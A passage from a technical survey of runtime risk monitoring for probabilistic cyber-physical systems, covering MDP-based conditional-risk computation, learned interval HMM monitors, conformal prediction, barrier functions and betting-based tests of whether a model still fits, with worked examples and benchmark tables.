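For example, the 32.33 is 1/30 · (1 − 0.03), since the third report would have to be wrong if the vehicle were on the runway. The 2.02 comes from comparing the two speeds of a vehicle that is on the runway at the second report. Driving slowly gives 1/2 · 32.33 − 1/2 · 28.00 ≈ 2.17 and driving fast gives a negative number, so the worst choice is to drive slowly. Multiplying 2.17 by the 28/30 chance of a correct report gives 2.02. One step earlier, at the start, the value is 0.81 thousandths, which is positive, so the monitor raises an alarm. With a threshold of 5%, the same calculation gives about −0.80 thousandths, and the monitor raises no alarm.

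A vehicle that always drives fast would have only about a 1.2% probability of being on the runway. The worst-case vehicle drives slowly, but speeds up if it is still on the left before the last step.

### Why fixing λ makes the choices separable

Gürtler and Kaminski also explain why conditional probabilities resist a simple backward calculation. In one of their programs, a fair coin first decides between two branches. The first returns "true" with probability 0.75. The second offers an open choice between two options:

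- an observation that succeeds with probability 0.5, followed by "true" with probability 0.5
- an observation that succeeds with probability 0.05, followed by "true" with probability 0.05

Within the second branch, the first option is clearly the better way to get "true". Over the whole program, however, the conditional probability of "true" is 2/3 with the first option and about 0.72 with the second. The second option nearly always fails its observation, and failed runs are excluded, so the runs that remain come mostly from the first branch, which is more likely to return "true". The best choice in the second branch therefore depends on the first branch's probability of returning "true". If that probability were 0.55 instead of 0.75, the first option would be better overall.

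Fixing λ removes this dependence. With λ = 0.7, the first option contributes 0.5 · (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.1 to the test value, before the factor for the coin, and the second contributes 0.05 · (0.05 − 0.7) = −0.0325. The second is therefore better, regardless of the other branch. The program can settle each state separately because λ contains all the information a local choice needs about the rest of the model.

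Gürtler and Kaminski use the 2026 method in place of restarts because their compiler produces MDPs without loops.

### From a threshold test to a number

A monitor that only decides whether to raise an alarm at a fixed λ needs one test per observation. If an operator wants to see the risk itself, the program can find it by *bisection*. It starts with the bounds 0 and 1, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the risk. Each test halves the interval, so about twenty tests give a precision of one in a million.

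Schedulers that make the trace impossible have a test value of 0. This cannot create a false "above λ", but bisection also has to detect when the risk is at least λ, and a value of 0 could wrongly indicate this when every scheduler that allows the trace has a negative value. Češka and colleagues therefore change the model first. They find the states that the system can visit while avoiding the evidence forever, merge them into the starting state, and make the scheduler commit to one way out of it. This preprocessing also shrinks the model, and in a few of their benchmarks the result is tiny.

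Bisection can often stop early. For a fixed scheduler, the test value is one fixed number minus λ times another, so its graph against λ is a straight line. If the same scheduler has the highest line at both the lower and upper bounds, no other line can rise above it in between. That scheduler is then the worst one, and the program can compute its conditional probability with a single division.

In an example from the 2026 paper, the test at λ = 1/2 is positive and the test at 3/4 is negative. The same scheduler is worst in both, so the program stops and computes (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The two-state example with the rule that A must show x at least 10% of the time needs four tests. The values at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 are negative and the value at 1/16 is positive. The worst scheduler uses the 10% minimum in all four tests, and the risk is 0.01/0.109, or about 0.092. In the runway example, the worst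 driver begins slowly at λ = 3% but fast at 5%, so the program would have to continue.

Češka and colleagues also tried using both the size and the sign of the test value to tighten the bounds, but this did not beat plain bisection with early stopping. Another refinement, for exact answers, tests the fraction with the smallest denominator in the interval instead of the midpoint. This is guaranteed to find the answer eventually because the answer is a fraction.

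### How the new method performs

Češka and colleagues compared the methods on 318 benchmarks from runtime monitoring, Bayesian networks, communication protocols and other sources, with ten minutes for each. They counted an answer as wrong only if it was off by more than a thousandth of the true value, and ignored differences between extremely small numbers. The restart method with ordinary floating-point arithmetic gave wrong answers on 171 benchmarks, while bisection with early stopping gave none.

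The figure of 171 shows that an unrolled model with restarts can give badly wrong numbers without warning. It does not estimate how often a deployed monitor would fail, because the instances from the monitoring models were deliberately chosen to be hard. The new method's floating-point version also relies on value iteration, so it has no formal guarantee either, but it avoids the loops that make value iteration go wrong.

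With exact arithmetic, the restart method ran out of time on 60 benchmarks and plain bisection on 106, because finding a fraction with a huge denominator by bisection takes many tests. Bisection with early stopping ran out of time on only 9.

They then repeated the 2021 monitoring experiment on four of its models, with ten traces of 250 observations each. The table gives the average time in seconds for a whole trace, with the time for the slowest in brackets.

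| Model | 2021 program | Restarts inside Storm | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport B | 21.7 (23.9) | 6.71 (12.2) | 0.42 (0.54) |
| Evading, hidden direction | 1.37 (2.67) | 0.35 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.12) |
| Evading, limited view | 17.6 (54.1) | 6.62 (24.8) | 0.86 (1.71) |
| Refuelling A | 3.38 (6.13) | 1.00 (1.39) | 0.29 (0.38) |

The new method was about 12 to 52 times as fast as the 2021 program. Moving the restart construction into Storm, with the new preprocessing, made it about 3 to 4 times as fast. Replacing the restarts made it another 3 to 16 times as fast, with the largest gain on the airport model.

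On average, the new method took between 0.4 and 3.4 milliseconds per observation. That is fast enough for many control systems, but the measurements cover whole traces and do not show the longest time taken for a single answer, which matters most when a plane has to wait for the result. The experiment also left out filtering. In 2021, filtering completed every trace on the refuelling A model and on the evading model with a hidden direction, but none on airport B and at most half on the evading models with a limited view. Filtering still has the advantage that its updates do not slow down as the trace gets longer.

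### Schedulers with less information

A faster calculation also helps reduce the needless alarms caused by schedulers with too much information. Finding the worst scheduler that must pick the same action in all states of a group is NP-hard, but Češka and colleagues give a method that often succeeds by solving many problems without this restriction.

The program first computes the highest conditional probability over all schedulers. If this is below λ, no restricted scheduler can reach λ, so the program stops. It also stops if the probability is at least λ and the scheduler that attains it respects the groups. Otherwise, that scheduler picks different actions, say α and β, in two states of one group. The program then splits the problem in two, forbidding α throughout the group in one half and β in the other, and repeats the procedure on both.

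In a small example with threshold λ = 0.6, the unrestricted maximum risk is 2/3, but the scheduler that reaches it picks different actions in two states where the restriction requires the same action. After the split, one half of the model cannot produce the evidence, and the other has a maximum risk of 5/9. The restricted risk is therefore below the threshold, so an alarm based on the unrestricted maximum would be unnecessary.

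The same search can check a finished monitor before anyone uses it, by looking for a trace on which the monitor would miss an alarm. Češka and colleagues ran it on two such problems based on the airport model. The larger had 115 states and about 1.8 × 10^14 permitted schedulers. The new method solved it in 21 seconds with floating-point arithmetic and in 39 seconds with exact arithmetic. With restarts, the exact version took 361 seconds, and the floating-point version had not finished after 15 minutes.

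## Learning the model from data

The calculations so far start from a known model. An engineer may have a simulator of the aircraft or logs from the robot, but nobody knows the exact probability that a camera misreads a vehicle's position or that the vehicle starts to cross. Skurka and colleagues learn the model from recorded runs and keep an interval for each probability, which stays wide where they have little data.

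Their models are HMMs, so the choices that an MDP leaves open also get probabilities, estimated from how often each choice occurred in the data. This removes many of the needless alarms that implausible schedulers cause. But unlike with an MDP, the computed risk is valid only if drivers keep behaving as they did in the recorded runs.

### Ideal and cautious monitors

Skurka and colleagues judge a learned monitor by comparing it with an *ideal monitor*, the function from traces to numbers that has the smallest mean squared error. The error in a run is the difference between the monitor's number and the true state risk r at the end of the path. The mean weights each possible run by its probability.

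A monitor can choose its number for each trace separately, so it is enough to minimise the error for one trace at a time. On the icy road, after the reports dry, icy, icy, r is 1 with probability 13/22 and 0 with probability 9/22. If the monitor reports m, its mean squared error is

13/22 · (1 − m)² + 9/22 · m².

This is smallest at m = 13/22, where it is about 0.24. Reporting 1 gives 0.41, and reporting 0 gives 0.59. In general, the minimum is at the average of r given the trace, so the ideal monitor for an HMM reports exactly the trace risk.

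The ideal monitor depends on how error is measured. The mean absolute error, for instance, is smallest when the monitor reports the median of r. If a dangerous state with r = 1 had a probability of 0.4 and r were 0 otherwise, the median would be 0, and the ideal monitor by this measure would report no risk.

A *cautious monitor* reports at least as much risk as the ideal monitor on every trace. A monitor that always reports 1 is cautious but useless, so Skurka and colleagues look for a cautious monitor whose reports are, on average, as close as possible to the ideal monitor's.

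### Hidden Markov models with intervals

An *interval HMM* has lower and upper bounds on its transition and starting probabilities, and represents every HMM whose probabilities lie within those bounds. The sensor's error rates can be uncertain too, because splitting the states, as in the unrolling construction, turns these rates into transition probabilities.

The interval monitor computes the trace risk for every HMM within the bounds and reports the highest. If the true HMM lies within the bounds, the monitor is cautious, because the highest risk cannot be lower than the risk under the true HMM, which is what the ideal monitor reports. The monitor also uses the highest state risks r that the intervals allow.

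An interval HMM represents infinitely many HMMs, so the monitor cannot check each one. Skurka and colleagues instead turn the interval HMM into an MDP. In each state, the scheduler picks a distribution over the next states that respects the intervals. The unrolling algorithm can then compute the highest trace risk in this MDP, and checking whether that risk exceeds a threshold takes polynomial time.

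A state with many successors can have very many extreme distributions, but the program doesn't have to list them. For a fixed threshold, it can give each successor its lowest permitted probability, then distribute the rest, starting with the successor that raises the test value most.

The scheduler can choose again at every step, as it could for the sensor with an unknown but constant error rate, so the computed risk can exceed the maximum over fixed HMMs.

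### A three-state example

Skurka and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the three-state system whose state risks appeared earlier. It starts in s0, which always shows blue. States s1 and s2 both show orange, and s2 is the failure state.

- From s0, the system moves to s1 with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and to s2 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3.
- From s1, it stays or returns to s0, with probability 1/2 each.
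- It never leaves s2.

The state risks for a horizon of one step were 0.3 in s0, 0 in s1 and 1 in s2.

Let p be the unknown probability of moving from s0 to s2. In the MDP, s0 has two extreme actions, one with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.3, and mixing them gives every value in between. After the trace blue, orange, the system is in s2 with probability p and in s1 otherwise. The trace risk is therefore p, and the monitor reports its highest value, 0.3.

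Extending the example by one more orange shows how the uncertainty can grow. From s1, the system shows orange again with probability 1/2, while from s2 it always does. Bayes' rule gives

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

This is 0.18 for p = 0.1 and 0.46 for p = 0.3. The possible risks now span 0.28, although the possible values of p still span only 0.2. If the third report is blue instead, the system must be back in s0, and the monitor again outputs 0.3.

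### Updating the intervals from counts

The intervals come from a method called *linearly updating intervals*, which Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, developed for learning MDPs. Suppose the training runs visit a state N times and a certain successor follows k times. The new bounds are

- new lower bound = (n · old lower bound + k) / (n + N)
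- new upper bound = (n · old upper bound + k) / (n + N)

The number n is the *strength* of the old interval. The old interval counts as n earlier observations, so a high strength makes it slow to change. After each update, the strength increases by N.

Each interval has two strengths. The higher one applies when the new frequencies agree with the old intervals. The lower one applies when they conflict, so that conflicting data have a greater effect.

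The experiments by Suilen and colleagues use strengths of 5 and 10 and a starting interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999. With these settings, if a vehicle on the right moves to the middle in 30 of 100 visits, the interval shrinks to 0.27–0.36. If it then moves in 60 of the next 100 visits, the new data conflict with that interval, and it changes to 0.43–0.48. The new interval lies entirely outside the old one, so the method can correct an early mistake.

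The training runs must record the true states, because the method counts transitions between them. A simulator or a test vehicle with extra instruments can record these states. Learning an HMM from the observations alone is also possible, but Skurka and colleagues point out that the usual algorithm, Baum–Welch, depends heavily on the initial guess.

The method also requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible. Skurka and colleagues derive them from domain knowledge such as Newtonian physics. If the modeller leaves out a possible transition that leads to a crash, the model gives it probability 0, and the monitor may miss the danger.

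With enough data for every state, all the intervals converge to the true probabilities, and the monitor converges to the ideal one. Until then, the intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true probabilities, and the proof that the monitor is cautious assumes that they do. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) makes the same point about MDPs learned this way, but adds that in experiments the method has given tighter results that were still sound.

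The problem arises because the update formula shrinks an interval's width in proportion to 1/N, while the typical sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. With a true probability of 0.3, a starting strength of 10 and data that arrive in one batch, the interval contains 0.3 about 73% of the time after 100 visits. After 10,000 visits, the interval is only 0.001 wide while the typical sampling error is about 0.005, so it contains 0.3 only about 10% of the time. The misses are then very small and have little effect on most risk estimates, but the monitor is no longer provably cautious.

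Suilen and colleagues also describe intervals that do come with a guarantee. They use Hoeffding's inequality, by which an observed frequency from N visits lies within

√(ln(2/γ) / (2N))

of the true probability, except with probability γ. To cover a whole model, one has to divide the permitted error among all its transitions. For a model with 5,557 transitions, like one of the airport models below, and a total error of 1%, the margin is about 0.26 on each side after 100 visits and 0.026 after 10,000. A monitor with such wide intervals would raise many more false alarms.

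Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the probabilities never change. Linearly updating intervals can adapt to a change if their strength has an upper limit, so that old data gradually count for less. Suilen and colleagues tested this by swapping the transition probabilities in a 30-state model partway through learning. Their method was the only one that found the best decision rule both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster when the limit was lower.

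### Sampling where the risk is uncertain

Ordinary simulation visits common states over and over and rare ones hardly at all. The intervals around common states become narrow quickly, while those around rare states stay wide, and dangerous states are often rare. Skurka and colleagues therefore direct the sampling with a refinement loop:

1. Sample some traces from the system.
2. For each trace, compute the lowest and the highest risk that the current intervals allow.
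3. If the average gap between the two is below a chosen limit, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the traces with a wide gap, pick states that the system may have reached along them, and start new simulations from those states.
5. Update the intervals with the new runs, add fresh traces to the ones that still have a wide gap, and return to step 2.

In the three-state example, the trace "blue, orange" has a gap of 0.2. This gap comes entirely from the unknown probability of moving from s0 to s2, so the loop would start more runs in s0.

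Choosing where the runs start does not distort the transition frequencies, because in a Markov model the next state depends only on the current one. But this requires a simulator that can start in any state, because a physical aircraft or robot cannot.

Skurka and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the states. The first uses prefixes of different lengths from each uncertain trace. The second checks whether the uncertainty comes mainly from what happened during the trace or from what may happen after it, and samples accordingly. The second was only marginally better on average.

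A narrow gap means that the risk varies little across the probabilities the learned intervals allow, but the estimated risk can still be wrong. The loop stops even if the intervals have shrunk so far that they no longer contain the true probabilities.

### How well the learned monitors work

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on models of landing aircraft, robots that may collide, and the board game snakes and ladders, where the "risk" is the probability of reaching the final square. For each model, they learned a monitor from simulated runs and tested it on 500 new traces, or fewer for the largest models. They repeated everything ten times. Because they had the true models, they could also compute the ideal monitor's reports.

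The experiments compared the interval monitor with two model-free methods, which learn to predict risk directly from traces. One was a simple regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction, which attaches error bounds to predictions. Each method received the largest number of samples that the refinement loop had used.

The table gives the missed-alarm and false-alarm rates, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. In the "coarse" versions, the learner received only some of the state variables.

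| Model | Rate | Ideal monitor | Interval HMM | Regression | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A, 1,170 states | missed | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.748 | 0.383 |
| | false | 0.164 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.503 |
| Airport A, coarse | missed | 0.713 | 0.675 | 0.754 | 0.317 |
| | false | 0.167 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.591 |
| Snakes and ladders, coarse | missed | 0.689 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.506 |
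| | false | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.493 |

The missed-alarm rates look high, even for the ideal monitor, because the average includes very high thresholds at which hardly any trace triggers an alarm. An operator would choose a much lower threshold. The average missed-alarm rate equals 1 minus the average risk that the monitor reports on unsafe traces, and the average false-alarm rate equals the average risk that it reports on safe ones.

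A good cautious monitor should miss slightly fewer alarms and raise slightly more false alarms than the ideal one, as the interval monitor does in all three cases. Regression misses more alarms than the ideal monitor. The conformal monitor misses the fewest, but only because it reports high risks in general. On the coarse board game, its average report was 0.494 on unsafe traces and 0.493 on safe ones, so on average it did not distinguish them. The ideal monitor's averages were 0.311 and 0.043.

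The comparison somewhat favours the interval method. The test systems were Markov models, and in the full versions the learner had access to their states and possible transitions, which the model-free methods lacked. Skurka and colleagues also note that the conformal method was designed for systems that move without randomness.

In another experiment, Skurka and colleagues compared the interval monitor with one based on an ordinary HMM, learned from the same amount of data by setting each probability to its observed frequency. On a 1,001-state model of two robots, the ordinary HMM monitor underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, as expected when errors can go in either direction. The interval monitor almost never underestimated the risk, but its average false-alarm rate was 0.214, compared with 0.171 for the ordinary HMM and 0.170 for the ideal monitor.

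Most of the underestimates were very small. To show that they can be large, Skurka and colleagues built a model with 15 sections, each harder to reach than the last. An ordinary HMM was learned from so few samples of the remote sections that its probabilities there could be far off, and it rated some high-risk traces as low-risk. The interval monitor overestimated the risk in these sections because its intervals were still wide. The model is artificial, but safety work often involves rare situations with little data.

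The refinement loop helped more on some models than on others. On a coarse model of two robots, the average distance from the ideal monitor's report was 0.047 with refinement and 0.075 without it, and the loop needed about two thirds of the data to do as well as ordinary sampling. On the smaller airport model, the average distance was 0.012 with refinement and 0.014 without it.

The times below are for a model of two robots with 2,161 states and traces of 12 observations.

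| Monitor | Learning time (seconds) | Time per trace (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HMM | 9 | 1.8 |
| Interval HMM with refinement | 110 | 20 |
| Regression | 10 | 0.003 |
| Conformal prediction | 345 (on a graphics processor) | 1.6 |

The interval monitor is the slowest at run time, but at 20 milliseconds per trace it can still assess about 50 such traces a second. Skurka and colleagues had not tried to optimise its speed.

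### Missing variables and large models

The convergence guarantee no longer holds if the learned model leaves out a relevant state variable. Suppose a vehicle's speed affects whether it will cross the runway, but the model records only its position. The probability of crossing from a given position then depends on how the vehicle got there, so no single estimate is correct for all runs. More data would narrow the interval around an average of fast and slow vehicles, and even a very narrow interval could underestimate the danger from a fast one.

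This happened to some extent in the coarse board game. The interval monitor missed more alarms than the ideal monitor at some thresholds, although it missed slightly fewer on average over all thresholds. It still underestimated the risk on fewer traces than the ordinary HMM. In the other coarse models, the monitor stayed cautious but was generally less accurate than with the full set of variables.

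Model size was a more serious obstacle. Skurka and colleagues report that none of the methods learned a reasonable monitor for an airport model with 10,760 states or for the coarse version of one with 21,520. They suspect that the refinement loop stopped too early and that collisions were too rare in the data. The experiment on the full version of the larger model did not finish within 12 hours. The exact algorithms of Junges and colleagues could monitor airport models of this size and larger when the model was given, so learning the model is harder than monitoring with it for these systems.

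### Predictors with a conformal error bound

A model-free monitor does not require choosing which states and transitions to include. The conformal method in the comparison comes from *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021). It uses the latest observations to predict whether the system will reach an unsafe state within the horizon. One version makes this prediction with a single neural network, while the other uses one network to estimate the hidden states and a second to make the prediction from them.

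A trained network can be wrong, so Cairoli and colleagues add *conformal prediction*. They set aside some labelled examples for calibration and score each one as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. For a new trace, the monitor computes a score in the same way for each possible answer, "safe" or "unsafe". It rejects any answer whose score is unusually high compared with the calibration scores. The remaining answers form the prediction region, which may contain one answer, both or neither.

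With an error level of 5%, the region contains the correct answer with 95% probability. This holds for any network and any data distribution, even with a limited number of calibration examples. It requires the new trace and the calibration examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive observations from one run are not. In the experiments, coverage stayed close to 95% even with successive observations.

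The 95% guarantee is an average over all traces, so a monitor can meet it and still be wrong on the traces that matter most. If 4% of traces are dangerous, a monitor that always predicts "safe" is right on 96% of traces and meets the guarantee. The 95% is also not the probability of failure given the current trace, which is what a risk monitor reports.

Cairoli and colleagues tested the method on six systems, including an inverted pendulum and a helicopter model with 28 variables. For the helicopter, the monitor received only a noisy measurement of altitude. The two-network version predicted correctly 98.4% of the time for the pendulum and 99.8% for the helicopter. Another classifier flagged about 9% of that version's predictions as unreliable, including most of the errors.

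These systems had noisy sensors but deterministic movement, so each true state had one correct prediction. If movement is random, the same state may or may not lead to a crash, and even a perfect network cannot predict which will happen. This probably explains much of the method's poor performance on the models of Skurka and colleagues.

Other conformal monitors predict a quantity instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulated F-16 that must stay at least 60 feet above the ground. A neural network predicts the aircraft's height over the next five time steps, and the monitor computes the smallest margin above 60 feet.

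To bound the error, Zhao and colleagues run the predictor on 2,000 calibration flights and record how much it overestimated the margin in each. They sort these errors and take the 1,601st smallest as the bound C. The error of a new flight under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it is at most C with at least 80% probability. If the predicted margin is greater than C, the aircraft will stay above 60 feet with at least that probability.

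*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) is a proof of concept that applies conformal prediction to warnings for test pilots. It combines a prediction model with a comparison to the most similar past cases.

### When conditions shift

The conformal guarantee depends on conditions in deployment being similar to those in calibration. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons a guarantee from training data may no longer hold. In the F-16 example, Zhao and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the random noise in height from 3 to 3.5 feet after calibration. The ordinary bound then covered fewer than the guaranteed 80% of flights.

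As a remedy, they assume a limit ε on how far the conditions can shift, measured by the *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If a bound covers 94.2% of calibration flights and no probability can change by more than 0.142, it still covers at least 80% of deployed flights. With 2,000 calibration flights, the bound becomes about the 1,885th smallest error instead of the 1,601st. In the experiment, the larger bound restored the coverage.

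The remedy stops working when ε reaches the permitted failure probability, because the bound would then have to cover every possible error, which no finite number does. A monitor allowed to fail in 20% of runs can tolerate a shift of 0.142, but one allowed to fail in only 1% can't tolerate a shift of even 0.01, however much calibration data it has.

The method also requires knowing ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for a simulated robot arm by comparing 800 runs from each of the two conditions. An engineer with 800 runs from the real conditions could calibrate on those instead of estimating ε. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to swarms of drones in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. They acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly and treat it as a setting for making the monitor more robust. The guarantee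 then depends on ε being set high enough, much as the interval monitor's caution depends on the intervals containing the true probabilities.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses the same kind of enlarged bound to trigger a safety override when the worst predicted case would violate a requirement. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the deployment conditions. This weighting suits cases where the mix of situations changes but each situation still leads to the same outcome.

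### Continuous states

An interval HMM needs a finite list of states, but an aircraft's height and speed can take any value in a range. Dividing each quantity into ten steps gives a hundred states for two quantities and a million for six. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) describes a way to avoid this division when the equations of motion are known.

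A *barrier function* assigns each state a non-negative number. This number is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it does not increase from one step to the next while the system is safe. Its value in the starting state is therefore an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

To see why, suppose a random walk moves one unit left or right with equal probability, stops at 0 and is unsafe at 10. If x is the position, the average of x/10 stays the same at every step, so it remains 0.3 for a walk that starts at 3. If the walk reached 10 with a probability above 0.3, those runs alone would raise the average above 0.3, so the probability can be at most 0.3.

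Feng and colleagues extend this to observations, each of which places the system within a certain region at a certain time. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(unsafe later | observations) = P(unsafe later and observations) / P(observations).

One barrier function gives an upper bound p on the numerator and another gives a lower bound q on the denominator, so the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − p/q. Bounding the two separately is valid because the system has a fixed control rule and no open choices.

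Before the run, an optimisation program finds a barrier function that covers everything after the last observation. During the run, the monitor works backwards from the latest observation. At each earlier step, it averages the function over the possible next states, and at each observation time it sets the function to zero outside the observed region.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine small systems. Preparation took between 0.8 and 15 seconds. An update took at most 0.05 seconds with two observations but up to 5.6 seconds with five, which is too slow for many vehicles. Five observations raised the lower bound on the probability of success from 0.504 to 0.963 in one system and lowered it from 0.704 to 0.124 in another.

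Feng and colleagues interpret such a fall in the lower bound as a sign of reduced safety, but the bound can also fall because it has become less precise. If the observations are improbable, q is small, so any slack in p has a large effect on p/q.

The method does not need a finite list of states, but it still needs a correct model, including the equations of motion and the exact distribution of the random disturbances. It also assumes that observations are never wrong about the region, whereas the perception module at the airport sometimes reports the wrong position.

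## Testing at runtime whether the model still fits

The interval monitor of Skurka and colleagues is cautious only if the true probabilities lie within its intervals. A dirty camera or a new group of drivers can move them outside the intervals once the monitor is in service. An engineer can therefore add a second monitor that tests the model against the observations.

If a model involves no chance, a single observation can show that it no longer fits. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, which turns a verified model into runtime checks on whether sensor data comply with it. Probabilistic models rule out far less. If a robot has a 25% chance of slipping at each step, the model permits five slips in a row, though their probability is only about 0.001. The monitor therefore has to gather evidence over many steps without raising an alarm at every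 run of bad luck.

### Betting against the model

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) starts from a *robust model*, which gives a set of allowed distributions over the next observation after each history. An interval model is one example. The set is needed because a single learned distribution is almost certainly a little wrong, and a sensitive test would eventually reject it. The system is *consistent* with the robust model if its true next-step distribution is always in the allowed set, even if it is a different member of the set at every step.

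The monitor then plays a betting game. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step. Before each observation, it fixes a payoff e(x) of at least 0 for every possible outcome x. Its wealth is then multiplied by the payoff for the outcome that occurs. The bet is *fair* if

sum over x of p(x) · e(x) ≤ 1 for every admitted distribution p.

The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. For this kind of monitor, an alarm is false if the system is consistent with the model, even if the situation is dangerous.

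To see why the limit holds, suppose the system is consistent with the model. Fair bets cannot raise the monitor's expected wealth above 1, even if it stops betting once its wealth reaches 1/α. Let P be the probability that its wealth has reached 1/α by a given step. The runs where this happens alone contribute at least P/α to the expected wealth, so P is at most α. This holds for every step, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α, however long the run. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) describes it in plain terms: the odds of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets are at most 50/50.

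An ordinary significance test gives no such protection. Its 5% error rate applies to a single test, done at a time fixed in advance, and repeating the test after every observation makes a false alarm much more likely.

### The windy corridor

Kurečka and colleagues give the example of an agent in a row of cells that chooses to move left or right at each step. In the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips to the cell on the other side. In reality, a wind shifts 0.2 of the probability to the right, so a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.95 and a move to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the model's interval.

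Suppose the agent always tries to move right, and ignore the ends of the corridor. The monitor sets a payoff of 1.1 for a successful move and 0.4 for a slip. The expected payoff is highest when the success probability is 0.85, the highest the model allows. It is then 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair because the expected payoff never exceeds 1.

Wealth multiplies from step to step, so its logarithm adds up. In the wind, the logarithm grows on average by

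0.95 · ln(1.1) + 0.05 · ln(0.4) ≈ 0.045

per step. For α = 0.05, the wealth has to reach 20. Since ln(20) is about 3.0, this takes roughly 67 steps. If the true success probability were 0.75, as in the middle of the interval, the logarithm would fall by about 0.16 per step.

An expected payoff above 1 does not guarantee reliable detection. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and 0 for a slip is also fair, and its expected payoff in the wind is 1.12. However, the first slip permanently reduces the monitor's wealth to 0. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if it reaches 20 by starting with 19 successes in a row, which happens with probability 0.38.

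The fastest-growing fair bet pays the ratio of the true probability to the nearest admitted one, which is 0.95/0.85 for a success and 0.05/0.15 for a slip. It brings the time down from 67 steps to 59. The same calculation for other true values shows how much the size of the mismatch matters:

| True probability of success | Steps to an alarm, α = 0.05 | Steps to an alarm, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
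| 0.95 | 59 | 136 |
| 0.90 | 275 | 634 |
| 0.86 | 7,500 | 17,300 |

Making the false-alarm limit 50 times as strict slightly more than doubles the delay, while a mismatch close to the edge of the interval takes thousands of steps to detect. A better test cannot shorten these delays, because *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the average detection time of any valid test that is certain to detect the mismatch eventually. Apart from a constant, the bound is ln(1/α) divided by a measure of the distance between the true transition probabilities and the nearest ones the model allows. For independent moves like these, the constant is zero and the bound gives the figures in the table.

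### Why betting is enough

Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every monitor that respects the false-alarm limit α, some betting monitor also respects it and never raises its first alarm later than the original, so a designer needs to consider only betting monitors. The result holds for *polytopic* models, in which each admitted set consists of all mixtures of finitely many distributions, as in an interval model.

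The idea behind such a result is close to model checking. For any valid monitor, one can compute, after each history, the highest probability over all consistent systems that the monitor will ever raise an alarm. This probability is at most α at the start and 1 when the alarm sounds. It cannot rise on average from one step to the next, because it is already a maximum over all consistent next-step distributions and continuations. Dividing it by α therefore gives the wealth of a fair bettor, which starts at no more than 1 and reaches 1/α when the alarm sounds.

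This requires that the system be allowed to pick a new admitted distribution after every history. Suppose instead that the model admits every coin with a constant but unknown bias. A bet that pays more than 1 for heads is unfair if the coin always lands heads, and the same goes for tails, so the monitor's wealth can never grow. Yet a coin that alternates between heads and tails for a thousand tosses clearly does not fit the model. Detecting this requires a more general test, called an e-process.

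### What the monitor bets on

The true probabilities are unknown, so the monitor has to learn good bets during the run. Kurečka and colleagues divide the design into four parts: the features of the history the monitor uses, the rule that turns these features into weights on the possible outcomes, the construction that turns the weights into a fair bet, and the learning method. Only the bet construction affects validity, so a designer can choose the other three parts freely, and a bad choice there only delays the alarm.

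The oldest approach learns each transition separately. *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025) estimates the true transition probabilities from the run so far and multiplies the ratios of estimated to modelled probability. This test is for a single known chain, and Sethi and colleagues extend the approach to sets of chains. With enough data, such a test can detect any mismatch in the states the system keeps visiting, but it must learn the wind in every cell from scratch.

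Sethi and colleagues' test is optimal in the limit of very small α, but its threshold rises with the number of states. For a chain with 13 states, each visited 100 times, the threshold for the logarithm of the evidence is about 507, compared with 3 for a betting monitor at the same α. When Kurečka and colleagues tried the test on grid models with an unmodelled wind, it detected nothing.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces each prediction to a single score. The paper uses "alignment" to mean how well a model predicts the system. One of its measures is the Brier score, which takes the difference between each outcome's predicted probability and 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, then sums the squares of these differences. The monitor reports an interval that, with high probability, contains the average expected score at all times. It uses a small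 amount of memory that doesn't grow with the length of the run, and an update took about 0.26 milliseconds with a million possible outcomes.

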